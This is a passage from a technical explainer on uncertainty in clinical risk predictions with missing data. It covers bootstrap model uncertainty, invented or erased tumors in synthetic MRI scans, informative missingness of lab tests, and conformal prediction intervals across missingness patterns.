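Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show how large this doubt can be. From a dataset of 40,830 people with heart attacks, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days, they fitted one model to everyone and a second to a random 500 people, 35 of whom died. Both models had the same eight candidate inputs. To test each model's stability, they used the bootstrap, refitting the model 10,000 times, each time on a new sample of the same size drawn from its development patients with repeats allowed. Each refitted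 model then estimated the risk for the same five people. For one of them, the small model's original estimate was 24%, but the 95% interval across its refitted versions was about 8% to 58%. The large model's estimates varied far less.

Averaging over the refitted models can also move the estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, but the mean over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he would not have the biopsy. They expect such reversals mainly in people who are close to their threshold and whose distribution of possible risks is heavily skewed.

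Software can include uncertainty about both the missing inputs and the model by running each completion through a different bootstrap model, chosen at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that refitting the model moves the example patient's risk by about 10 points around 60% after a positive test, and by about 2 points around 5% after a negative one. Her total spread rises only from 22.0 to 22.5 points, because most of it comes from the missing test. But if the test comes back positive, only the 10 points of model uncertainty remain. Leaving out model uncertainty therefore does the most harm for patients whose records are nearly complete. It also helps to show the two kinds of uncertainty separately, since ordering a test reduces the first and only developing the model on more patients reduces the second.

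Few deployed tools could do this today, because developers would have to publish their bootstrap models, or the variances and covariances of the coefficients, and most publish only a formula. One exception is CRASH, a calculator for patients with brain injuries. For an invented 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%.

Predicted risks are less certain for people with combinations of inputs that were rare in the development data. Riley and colleagues cite a study of people starting chemotherapy in which the predictions for Black patients were more uncertain than those for other groups. The bootstrap also misses some faults because it reuses the same patients. When researchers tested a model of breast cancer recurrence on new patients, those with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk between about 25% and 45%.

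### Invented and erased tumors in synthetic scans

A missing input can also be a whole image. If a patient can't have the injected dye that makes active tumor tissue light up, a generative model can produce a synthetic contrast scan from the scans taken without dye. Errors in this kind of completion can look like anatomy.

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained models to convert FLAIR MRI scans into T1 scans, varying the share of training images with tumors from 0 to 100%. One model, an adversarial network called CycleGAN, learned from unpaired images. It removed tumors from patients' scans when its T1 training images were all healthy, and added tumors to healthy brains when those images all contained tumors. Its training rewards images that resemble the T1 collection as a whole, whether or not they match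 the patient. A plain model trained on paired images to minimize the error of each pixel was much less biased. Cohen and colleagues called their example a caricature but advised doctors not to interpret such images directly.

Newer models make subtler mistakes, which averages can hide. In *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation*, Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built three models that generate the contrast scan from three ordinary sequences and tested them on 335 patients with brain tumors. Software that outlined the enhancing part of the tumor reached an average overlap of 0.75 using the real contrast scan, 0.74 using the best synthetic one and 0.43 using none. But in one patient with a low-grade tumor, a diffusion model drew a bright ring around it, a typical sign of an aggressive tumor. In another patient, who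 had already had surgery, all three models missed a small bright spot at the edge of the operated area. The spot suggested that the tumor had returned, and treatment depended on that finding.

Synthetic breast images also often omit findings. In *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, a study of contrast mammography, three radiologists detected 87.4% of abnormal findings on the real images and 72.1% on the synthetic ones. They reported no invented structures. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* reports both false bright regions and tumors that were only partly enhanced.

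Other evaluations are more favorable. In *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026), two radiologists described synthetic and real brain scans in very similar terms, though lesion measurements were less precise when most sequences were missing. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues, 2026), four breast radiologists assessed 40 cases and judged the synthetic images sufficient for the same management decision in 70% of them.

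Some of these errors are unavoidable for any method that gives one answer. For example, two patients may have almost identical ordinary scans although only one has a small lesion that would light up with dye. A model that generates the same contrast scan for both is wrong about one of them. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove more generally that a method will invent small details if its outputs fit the measurements but lie too close together. Ordinary scans reveal some of what a contrast scan would show. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence*, the best model detected whether a tumor would light up with a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.83 across 1,109 test scans. When the inputs lack the necessary information altogether, as when a model generates a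 CT scan from a PET scan, *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) advises against using generative models.

Sampling should help here, because a correct model would draw the doubtful lesion in some images and leave it out of others. But the diffusion model that Gkotsis and colleagues tested draws five rough images and averages them before adding the detail, so the finished scan doesn't show whether the five differed.

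When researchers keep the draws separate, the spread does widen when images are missing. Nguyen and colleagues' five outlines of one patient's tumor differed only in a thin band at its edge when all four sequences were present. With the contrast-enhanced sequence alone, the outlines disagreed over most of the tumor, and two of the five left out almost all of it. This is only one patient, and the team did not test whether the errors fell in the areas where the outlines disagreed.

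Ou and colleagues tested whether the spread of repeated samples identifies bad synthetic images. They generated contrast CT scans of the aorta, the body's main artery, from ordinary CT and compared the blood-filled channel in the synthetic and real images, using 1,316 slices from 20 patients. The spread identified bad failures well, with a C-statistic above 0.9 when failure meant an overlap below 0.65. The C-statistic fell steadily as they raised the overlap required for an acceptable image. Among images that already looked good, the spread was a poor guide to which ones were wrong. Randomly switching off parts of the network during sampling, which varies the model as well as the noise, worked slightly better overall. A method that varied only the network's last layer was no better than chance at finding wrong pixels.

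A narrow spread can thus accompany a serious error. *ReDiff* (2026), which concerns sharpening scans from weak MRI machines, includes a case where predicted uncertainty was low but actual error was high, so the spread would have given no warning. A wide spread can also mislead, because repeated diffusion samples may differ only because the model has learned to copy the scanner's noise, as *ARCO* (2026) notes. On this evidence, repeated sampling is a reasonable way to filter out scans that have failed outright, but it would be rash to rely on it for a spot a few millimeters wide.

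### Hiding values that are known

The basic check on any of these methods is to compare its draws with the truth, which a hospital can do on its own records:

1. Take past patients whose results are on file, and hide some of them in the combinations in which the clinic's records usually have gaps.
2. Draw many completions for each patient from what is left.
3. For numbers, count how often the 90% intervals contain the hidden value. For yes-or-no results, group patients by predicted probability and count the positives.

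The faulty conditional that gave the example patient a 5% chance of a positive test would immediately fail a comparison with the hospital's files. It predicts 50 positive tests among 1,000 patients like her, but the files would contain about 200. The hospital can then run the risk model on both the completions and the real records, and check the same-decision probabilities the way Burnett and colleagues checked hard confidence on images.

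A single count over all patients is not enough because, as *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* points out, intervals that are too wide for some cases can make up for intervals that are too narrow for others. A method that ignored the known inputs and drew every cholesterol value from the whole population would get a perfect score. The hospital therefore needs to repeat the count within groups, such as older patients or those with several missing inputs, and also check accuracy.

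Synthetic scans have to be compared by lesion rather than by pixel. The best model Gkotsis and colleagues tested scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of image similarity, but it was one of the three that missed the returning tumor.

Like the Bern trial, this check tests the imputation and not the risk model, and it uses only values that somebody chose to record.

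## What if the reason a value is missing carries information?

Doctors choose whom to test for medical reasons, so untested patients may differ from tested ones even when all their recorded inputs match.

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give the example of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A clinician who expects a normal lactate does not measure it, so the missing value is probably lower than the measured ones. But if a worried doctor has just sent a sample to the laboratory and the result is still pending when the risk model runs, the missing value is probably higher than average. Software that checks only whether a number is present treats both cases the same.

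Laboratory values would be missing at random if the record contained all the doctor's reasons for ordering a test or not, such as a fever or low blood pressure. But doctors also react to things that no field captures, such as a patient who looks gray or seems confused. In *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, Domenico, Tillman and colleagues (2025) plan a model of blood clots acquired in hospital, using data from 132,561 admissions in Nashville. They state that laboratory values will not be missing at random, because staff order a test more readily when they suspect an abnormal result. They will fill the gaps with the median of the measured values, partly because multiple imputation would need extra models running in real time. Their plan includes a separate "missing" category for categorical inputs but not for laboratory values, so the model will treat an unmeasured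 value exactly like a measured one at the median.

### What a test order shows about the patient

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information laboratory test orders contain. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had a test, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with three-year survival for 233 of 272 common tests (86%).

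For 211 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and having a blood gas test was among the strongest signs of danger. For the other 22, which included routine checkup tests such as cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, those who had the test were more likely to survive. So a missing blood gas result is reassuring, while a missing cholesterol result is, if anything, a slightly bad sign.

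Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous such test. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved survival predictions based on age, sex and race. The timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of these (68%). Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). This is because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

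These models were deliberately crude, each using one test plus age, sex and race, so the study does not show that timing would predict better than the results in a model that used the full record. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, which may account for part of the timing effect, and the data are 20 years old. Still, the pattern held across so many tests that it would be unwise to assume a missing result carries no information about the patient.

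### The damage to the averaged prediction

The averaged prediction for the patient with the missing blood test is 16% because 20% of the *tested* patients with her known values were positive. If doctors skip the test in patients who look well, and only 5% of the untested patients would be positive, her true risk is 7.75% and the doctor should not treat her. If her test is pending because someone was worried, and half of such patients test positive, her true risk is 32.5%.

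| Share of patients like her who would test positive | True risk | Best decision without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.75% | Do not treat | 0.25 |
| 9.1% | 10% | Either | 0.45 |
| 20% | 16% | Treat | 0.40 |
| 50% | 32.5% | Treat | 0.25 |

The software reports a risk of 16%, a spread of 22 points and a same-decision probability of 0.2 in all four cases. It draws only from the results of tested patients, so the true values for untested patients don't affect its output. More draws would not correct the error. With 100,000 draws, the average would typically be within a tenth of a point of 16%, which is more than eight points too high in the first case and more than 16 points too low in the last.

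Hiding known results and comparing the draws with them would not expose the mistake either. In the hospital's files, 20% of tested patients were positive, and the software predicts 20%. The method passes this check because the conditional distribution is correct for the patients in the files, even though it is wrong for her.

In the first case, about 78 of every 1,000 untested patients like her would have the condition, and the error would lead the doctor to treat the other 922 needlessly. At her threshold, the net loss equals the harm of about 225 needless treatments.

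### Finding where the decision flips

The records cannot supply the missing proportion, but anyone can work out how far it would have to be from 20% to change the decision. If *q* is the share of untested patients like her who would test positive, her risk is

5% + 55% × q

This equals the 10% threshold when q is 5/55, or 9.1%, so treating her is right if at least one in eleven such patients would test positive. For a yes-or-no test, this sensitivity check takes one line of arithmetic.

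A doctor may find this difference easier to judge in terms of ordering habits. For 20% of tested patients but only 9.1% of untested ones to be positive, the odds that doctors order the test must be 2.5 times as high for patients who would be positive as for those who would be negative. Ordering it for 71% of the first group and 50% of the second would be enough. That takes only modest clinical judgment, so the decision to treat her is fragile.

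The case for testing her is much more robust. Across the range from 5% to 50%, the value of the test stays between 0.25 and 0.45 units, where one unit is the harm of treating a healthy person. If the test's downsides amount to less than 0.25 units, the doctor should order it whichever assumption is true.

For a numeric input, the software can add a fixed amount to every sampled value, recalculate the risk, and repeat with larger amounts until the decision changes. A clinician then judges whether untested patients could plausibly differ that much from tested ones. When many inputs are missing, the number of possible combinations of shifts grows quickly, so it makes sense to shift only the inputs that affect the risk most.

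A hospital can also estimate the share instead of guessing it, by testing a random sample of patients whom doctors would normally leave untested. If 20 of 100 were positive, the 95% interval for the share would run from about 13% to 29%, entirely above 9.1%. If five were positive, the interval would run from about 2% to 11%, which includes 9.1%, so the hospital would need a larger sample.

Past outcomes are easier evidence to get. If the records show that 78 of 1,000 untested patients later had the condition, 16% is clearly too high for them. This check works well for outcomes that are recorded whether or not the patient was tested, such as death, but badly for a disease that the missing test would have diagnosed, because some untested cases are never found.

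### Giving the model the missingness pattern

Developers can also use those outcomes to correct the prediction. They can add a missing indicator for each test, an input that equals 1 when the result is absent and 0 otherwise, and fit the risk model on tested and untested patients together. The model then learns that 7.75% of untested patients with her known values had the condition, without anyone needing to know how many would have tested positive. Fitting a separate model for each missingness pattern has the same effect.

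Catoire and colleagues explain that developers can estimate the risk given the known values and the pattern of gaps, whatever caused the gaps, because past records contain the values, the pattern and the outcome together. Estimating the risk given the known values alone is harder because it requires pooling tested and untested patients who share a test result, and nobody has the untested patients' results.

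In their example, a model predicts severe brain injury after an accident, and one input is whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a severe injury may be unable to answer. In these invented figures, 100 of 1,000 patients have a severe injury. Of those 100, 80 cannot answer, compared with 90 of the other 900. Of the 170 who cannot answer, 47% have a severe injury. Averaging the model's predictions over the two possible answers gives a risk of 10% at best, the rate among all 1,000, or 2.4% if the developers built the model only from patients who answered. Even a perfect guess about the blood thinners would not help much, because the informative fact is that the patient could not answer.

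A missing test result should be drawn from the distribution among untested patients, which can differ from the distribution among tested patients. Combining sampling with indicators lets a model approximate the effect of that difference. In Catoire and colleagues' simulations, sampling with indicators came very close to the lowest achievable error in all five scenarios, including those in which plain sampling did not. Only one input had missing values in those simulations, and the values went missing in the same way during development and testing.

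A hospital's software can usually distinguish a test that nobody ordered from one that is in the laboratory. If 5% of the unordered tests and 50% of the pending ones would be positive, and the two groups are equally large, a model with a single indicator for missing results estimates each patient's risk at about 20%, and the doctor treats them all. A model with separate indicators estimates 7.75% for patients whose test was not ordered and 32.5% for those whose result is pending.

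### When ordering habits change

An indicator is useful only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. Suppose a model with an indicator comes from a hospital where untested patients are the ones who look well, and is adopted by a second hospital whose laboratory closes at weekends. The untested patients there are those admitted on a Saturday or Sunday, and 20% of them would test positive. The model gives the example patient a risk of 7.75% when the correct risk is 16%, so she goes untreated. Plain sampling would give her the correct risk, although it would be wrong at the first hospital.

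*On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* notes that test ordering may vary with a country's resources and with how physicians tolerate uncertainty. Recording habits also change within a single hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* gives the hypothetical example of managers who start requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. The box had been informative because nurses filled it in selectively, and the new rule removes that information.

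The same study warns that clinicians may adapt to the model. A doctor who can get a risk estimate without a lactate result may stop ordering the test. Software that recommends tests would change which values are missing even faster, because the untested patients would increasingly be those for whom it had not recommended a test.

A missingness shift occurs when patients with the same underlying values have a different probability of a given pattern of gaps in use than in development. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best possible predictor is guaranteed to stay the same under such a shift only if the gaps depend solely on known values in both settings. So a hospital can change its testing rules without harm if the old and new rules depend only on recorded facts. This is a good reason to record why a doctor ordered a test,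 for instance as a triage score, and use that as an input.

Another set of experiments used 100,000 simulated records with 50 inputs each. Half the values were missing during development, and either a quarter or none were missing in use. When missingness depended on the outcome, as when sicker patients get more scans, models that used the missingness pattern beat even the true formula applied to complete data, because the pattern contained information about the outcome. After the shift from development to use, the same models often did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Imputation by chained equations, with five draws per missing value and the outcome used to impute during development, was among the weakest methods before the shift but kept its performance after it.

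The results were less stark when missingness depended only on the inputs. Before the shift, methods that used the pattern of missing values did about as well as those that ignored it. After the shift, the team's own neural network was the most robust method and did better than chained equations. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that ignoring the pattern helps mainly when it is extremely informative. In those cases, using the pattern also looks most attractive during development.

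Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, challenge the advice to leave out ordering patterns for robustness. They predicted deaths among 31,692 intensive care patients from 21 laboratory tests taken in the first day. Weekend patients who did well had fewer kinds of test than similar weekday patients, so the team trained models on weekday admissions and evaluated them on weekend ones. Their network receives indicators of which values are missing and the times between tests, and also learns to predict which tests will come next and when. It transferred better than models that ignored the ordering process, which lost accuracy both on weekend patients and overall.

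The two studies are compatible. The change from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is mild. The laboratory is the same and the customs are much the same, so most of what the orders reveal on weekdays still holds on weekends. Jeanselme and colleagues' theoretical argument covers only tiny shifts, and they concede that different medical settings are unlikely to be that similar. Their data come from a single hospital, so the weekend result is weak evidence about moving a model to another country.

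Digitale and colleagues found that the amount of missing data affected predictions more than the reason it was missing. They used records of 886 children in intensive care to create 300 datasets with artificial gaps, ranging from completely random ones to gaps that depended only on the unseen values. The result is somewhat reassuring, but staff measure these children every few hours, so an earlier reading usually gives a good idea of the missing one. The gaps also followed the same rule in development and testing, so the study did not test a change in that rule, which is what worsened predictions in Rockenschaub and colleagues' experiments.

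### Training on the wrong kind of gap

A missingness shift can also distort the stated chance that a decision will stand. Burnett and colleagues tested this with their direct estimator, which predicts how the answer would vary, without filling in the gaps. The data were maps from the video game StarCraft, and the task was to identify the map and the stage of the game. They trained one estimator with squares hidden at random, one with mostly the squares containing players' units hidden, and one with mostly empty squares hidden. They then tested each estimator on all three kinds of gap. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy, followed by the missing value calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated confidence that a prediction would stand and how often it did.

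| Hidden in training | Tested with random squares hidden | Tested with mostly occupied squares hidden | Tested with mostly empty squares hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random squares | 79.8%, 0.020 | 75.1%, 0.086 | 78.9%, 0.009 |
| Mostly occupied squares | 76.5%, 0.041 | 76.2%, 0.053 | 76.5%, 0.026 |
| Mostly empty squares | 79.3%, 0.041 | 71.4%, 0.136 | 80.2%, 0.010 |

For each kind of gap, the estimator trained on the same kind was the most accurate. Its lead on random gaps is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper its accuracy on them is 78.5%, which would put it behind the estimator trained with mostly empty squares hidden. Training on the opposite kind of gap clearly hurt accuracy. The worst result, an error of 0.136, came from the estimator trained on maps with mostly empty squares hidden and tested on maps with important squares hidden. The medical equivalent is a tool built where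 doctors skip tests they expect to be normal, then used on a ward where the worrying results are the ones still pending.

Burnett and colleagues recommend training with random gaps when nobody knows how values will go missing, because this performed best on average. A hospital that cares more about the worst case might prefer the estimator trained with mostly occupied squares hidden. That estimator was the most accurate only on the kind of gap it was trained on, but its accuracy never fell below 76% and its calibration error never rose above 0.053, while the randomly trained estimator's calibration error reached 0.086.

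## Can an interval be trusted whichever tests are missing?

The spread is only as reliable as the risk model and the learned conditionals used to produce it. Conformal prediction instead measures a model's errors on past patients and makes the intervals for new patients wide enough to cover errors of that size. A poor model gives wide intervals, but they still contain the true value at the chosen rate.

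### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a hospital predicts patients' platelet counts and wants intervals that contain the true count 90% of the time. The most common version has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one group of past patients.
2. Predict the counts of a second group, the comparison patients, and record how far off each prediction was.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. With 99 comparison patients, take the 90th.
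4. Report the new patient's predicted count plus or minus that error.

If the 90th smallest error among 99 comparison patients is 60 and the prediction is 210, the interval runs from 150 to 270. When a new patient from the same population is added, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is no larger than the 90th in 90% of cases. This works for any model and any distribution of errors, as long as the new patient and the comparison patients are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. With fewer than nine comparison patients, a 90% interval has to be infinitely wide.

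For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the result is a set of answers. The error is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. For the example patient with a 16% risk, "yes" has an error of 0.84 and "no" an error of 0.16. The set includes every answer whose error is within the cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives only "no". A cut-off of 0.9 gives both answers, which means the model cannot rule out either one at the chosen rate.

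A method could reach any coverage target by answering "either" for every patient, because that set always contains the truth. We therefore have to judge coverage together with the size of the sets. The sets also don't take the treatment threshold into account. At a threshold of 10%, the doctor should treat the example patient even if her set is "no".

### The average can hide the patients with gaps

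Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) that conformal intervals keep their overall coverage with almost any imputation method, including mean filling, and whatever the reason values are missing, even when they are missing not at random. The imputation only has to treat all patients alike, because the new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the calibration patients' errors.

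But this coverage is an average over all patients. When 80% of patients have complete records and their intervals have 95% coverage, the average is 90% even if coverage for everyone else is 70%.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients with her known values had the blood test, that the other 200 missed it by chance, and that all the model's risks are correct. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is an error of 0.6.

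| Patients | Number | Risk | Set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 160 | 60% | "either" | 100% |
| Negative test | 640 | 5% | "no" | 95% |
| No test | 200 | 16% | "no" | 84% |

Overall coverage is 93.6%, above the target, but the untested patients get a "no" that is wrong for 16% of them.

For numeric outcomes, Zaffran and colleagues derive how wide a 90% interval has to be when the outcome is a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs plus noise:

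width = 2 × 1.645 × √(β_mᵀ Σ_m|k β_m + σ²)

Here β_m holds the coefficients of the missing inputs, Σ_m|k is the covariance of those inputs given the known ones, and σ² is the noise variance that remains even with a complete record. The interval widens most when an input with a large coefficient is missing and the known inputs predict it poorly.

Kong, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, simulated such a case with three inputs, each missing for 20% of records at random. By the formula, the interval should be 3.3 wide for a complete record and 6.1 wide when the first two inputs are missing. A standard conformal method gave intervals about 4.3 wide for both, which contained the true value for 94% of complete records and 66% of records missing the first two inputs. Overall coverage was 90%.

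The gap can be larger with more inputs. Fan, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, simulated ten inputs and applied a standard conformal method after filling in the missing values. Overall coverage was 90.6%, but coverage was below 90% for more than 100 of the 1,024 missingness patterns and only 61.8% for the worst.

### Hiding the same inputs in the comparison patients

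Zaffran and colleagues address this problem by giving the comparison patients the same gaps as the new patient before measuring the prediction errors. If the new patient has no cholesterol result, the software hides the comparison patients' cholesterol results, fills them in with the usual imputation, predicts again and takes the cut-off from the new errors.

To set the cut-off for the untested patients in the running example, the software hides the test results of the 800 tested patients. The model then gives each tested patient a risk of 16%, and "no" is true for 672 of them, or 84%. That is below 90%, so the cut-off rises to 0.84 and the untested patients get "either".

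Some comparison patients lack inputs that the new patient has. Zaffran and colleagues propose two ways to handle them:

- **Exact masking** drops them. This gives intervals of about the right width but can leave too few patients. With ten inputs, each missing for 20% of patients at random, only about 34 of 250 comparison patients are usable for someone missing one input. If 40% of each input is missing, only two or three are.
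- **Nested masking** keeps everyone. When a comparison patient lacks a blood pressure that the new patient has, the software also hides the new patient's blood pressure for that one comparison. This discards information, so the intervals tend to be too wide.

For both methods, the proof of coverage for every missingness pattern assumes that values are missing completely at random and that knowing which ones are missing doesn't help predict the outcome once the inputs are known. Nested masking also requires predictions to become less certain whenever more inputs are missing. This doesn't always hold, because the example patient's outcome is harder to predict with a positive result than with no result.

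The first assumption matters in practice. With an 80% target, hiding the tests leads to a prediction of "no" for the example patient, which is right for 84% of the comparison patients. But if her test is pending because a doctor was worried, her risk is the 32.5% calculated earlier, and "no" is right only 67.5% of the time.

Zaffran and colleagues also tested the remedy on 28,855 severely injured patients, predicting their platelet count on arrival at the hospital. Platelet count is related to dangerous bleeding and hard to measure quickly. The model used seven inputs, with 7% of values missing on average. For every pattern of missing inputs they examined, hiding the same inputs brought coverage closer to 90% and made the intervals narrower on average. The standard method's coverage fell below 90% for patients with complete records, so patients with missing values are not always the ones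 with low coverage. The team left out seven patterns with 200 patients or fewer, although coverage is hardest to secure for rare patterns.

The same approach can produce an interval for the risk itself. A hospital can hide inputs in past complete records, treat the risk calculated from each full record as the outcome, and measure how far the averaged prediction was from it. The full-record risk depends only on the inputs, so the gaps cannot add information about it beyond what the inputs provide. The hospital still has to assume that patients with gaps resemble those with complete records.

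### Rare patterns and the limits of any guarantee

Ideally, a method would guarantee coverage for every missingness pattern without assumptions about why values are missing. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, proved that such a method is useless for rare patterns. If a pattern occurs with probability P among *n* past patients and the target is 90%, the interval must be infinitely wide with a probability of at least

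90% − P × √(n + 1)

With 10,000 past patients and a pattern of missing tests that affects one in 1,000, the formula gives 80%. For a diagnosis, this means each possible answer must appear in the prediction set at least 80% of the time, however clear the case. For a pattern that affects one patient in 100, the formula gives a negative number and so imposes no limit.

The proof uses a second population that matches the real one except that patients with the rare pattern can have any outcome. About ten of the 10,000 patients have the pattern, too few to tell the two populations apart reliably. A method whose guarantee holds for both populations must therefore give patients with the pattern intervals wide enough for the second.

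Useful intervals are possible for rare patterns if values are missing completely at random and the gaps carry no extra information about the outcome, because the software can then learn about those patterns from other patients. Neither assumption alone removes the limit. Exact and nested masking rely on both.

The 2024 paper also generalizes the two methods by letting a hospital keep any chosen subset of the comparison patients, such as those who lack at most one input that the new patient has. Keeping more patients makes the intervals more stable but wider. The method can predict diagnoses as well as numbers. Fan and colleagues point out that its proof for individual patterns of missing inputs allows twice the intended error rate, so a 90% target guarantees only 80% coverage.

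In simulations, coverage was better than the proof guarantees. It held in five settings where values were missing at random and 11 where they were missing not at random. Unless the imputation was accurate enough, coverage failed when the fact that a value was missing helped predict the outcome, as when a severe head injury stops a patient from answering a question.

### Narrower intervals by weighting

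Newer methods are designed to avoid both the small samples of exact masking and the excess width of nested masking. Kong and colleagues start from exact masking but give more weight to comparison patients who resemble the new one. Their second method, localized prediction, also estimates how large the model's errors usually are for similar patients. Both methods' guarantees for each pattern of missing tests still assume that values are missing completely at random.

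The table continues their three-input simulation. Each cell gives the coverage and then the average width.

| Method | Complete record | Second input missing | First two inputs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest possible, from the formula | 90%, 3.3 | 90%, 4.8 | 90%, 6.1 |
| Exact masking | 89%, 3.8 | 89%, 5.7 | 90%, 7.4 |
| Nested masking | 98%, 6.0 | 99%, 8.5 | 100%, 11.3 |
| Weighted | 90%, 3.6 | 90%, 5.9 | 92%, 7.8 |
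| Localized | 90%, 3.6 | 90%, 5.8 | 91%, 7.6 |

Kong and colleagues describe their methods as more efficient than both exact and nested masking. Their intervals are far narrower than those of nested masking. In this test, where values were missing completely at random, their intervals were slightly wider than those of exact masking whenever the second input, which has the largest coefficient, was missing. When it was known, they were mostly slightly narrower. Their real data are economic. For predictions of foreign investment in Chinese provinces, localized intervals were 3.0 wide with all three inputs and 5.5 wide without the most important one.

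Fan and colleagues keep all the comparison patients and combine conformal prediction with multiple imputation:

1. Fill the gaps in the comparison patients' records with random draws. The outcomes of these patients are known, so the draws can use them.
2. Hide the inputs that the new patient lacks.
3. Give each comparison patient a weight, which is higher if such patients are more common among real patients with the new patient's gaps than among the filled-in records.
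4. Take the cut-off from the weighted errors.

A variant uses the weights to decide at random which comparison patients to keep, and then gives those it keeps equal weight.

If the weights are exactly right and the draws can produce any value that real patients have, the guarantee holds for every pattern and every reason for missingness, even values missing not at random. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because knowing the exact weights amounts to knowing how patients with a given pattern differ from the others. In practice, a classifier has to estimate the weights from past patients, and it has few examples of rare patterns. Coverage can then fall below the target by an amount that depends on how wrong the weights are.

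With ten simulated inputs and half of all values missing, the intervals were on average 30% narrower than those of nested masking, and coverage was close to 90% for each pattern. On real data about the strength of concrete, they were 10 to 12% narrower when values were missing completely at random. The random-selection variant's intervals were 7.5% narrower when values were missing at random. With 100 inputs, coverage fell to about 88% for the weighted version but stayed at 91% for the random-selection variant. Exact masking never had enough cases to give a finite interval.

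The weights contributed little in the simulation. When the team hid the same inputs but left out the weights, coverage for the worst pattern was still about 89%. Most of the benefit came from hiding the inputs, at least where the imputation was good. The weights would matter much more at a hospital whose values are missing not at random.

### Leaving uncertain values unfilled

Another cautious option is to fill in only the values the imputation model can estimate well and leave the rest blank, using a risk model that accepts missing inputs.

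Weatherhead and Goldenberg (2025), in *Impute With Confidence*, estimated the uncertainty of imputed values for six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, recorded hourly during the first day of intensive care. The data came from three databases of between 12,859 and 113,381 patients each. Their networks filled each gap 16 times with random parts switched off, and they used the standard deviation of the 16 values as the uncertainty. In all three databases, values with a higher standard deviation had larger errors.

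They then predicted deaths in hospital after filling different shares of the gaps, starting with the most certain values. Predictions were best with 60% of the gaps filled in one setting and 20% in another. Many other combinations of network, database and type of gap showed no clear best share. The method has no guarantee, and the best share has to be found by trial. The team also excluded patients with more than 12 hours of continuous missing data for any vital sign, which removed the longest and probably hardest gaps to fill.

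*SafeImpute* adds a guarantee to this idea. It estimates missing values of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, for patients with diabetes. A network links each visit to the patient's neighboring visits and to similar visits by other patients. An estimate gets a higher risk score if it changes a lot when the software randomly drops some of these links, or if the visit has few links. The software releases an estimate only if its risk score is much lower than the scores of past estimates that turned out to be badly wrong.

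The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of released values with an unacceptable error. It requires the new visits to be exchangeable with the comparison visits.

| Data | Unacceptable error | Target rate | Actual rate | Share of values released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.6 points or more | 15% | 0% | 11% |
| MIMIC-III | 1 point or more | 35% | 36.7% | 9% |
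| MIMIC-IV | 1 point or more | 35% | 34.4% | 18% |

The 36.7% figure does not violate the guarantee, which applies to the average over many repetitions. The perfect Mayo Clinic result is weak evidence, because the reported fractions correspond to only six released values out of 53. The team also chose each target after seeing how many values it would release, but the guarantee assumes the target is fixed in advance.

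Even where the guarantee holds, a target of 35% allows about a third of the released values to be wrong by a full point or more. A risk model that treats them as measurements would still be overconfident. The other 82 to 91% of patients get no value. The evaluation also covered only results that staff had chosen to measure.

### Raising the uncertainty according to what is missing

In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) skip missing inputs instead of filling them in, and adjust the model's uncertainty estimates. Their network uses brain scans, genetic and demographic data, and spinal fluid proteins to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition.

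The team measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, which is 0 for a risk of 0 or 100% and 1 for a risk of 50%. They raised the entropy in proportion to the importance of whatever type of data was missing, which they estimated from how much accuracy dropped when they shuffled those data between patients. If the adjusted entropy exceeded 0.9, the software withheld the prediction. Without the adjustment, this cut-off withholds predictions of a risk between about 32% and 68%.

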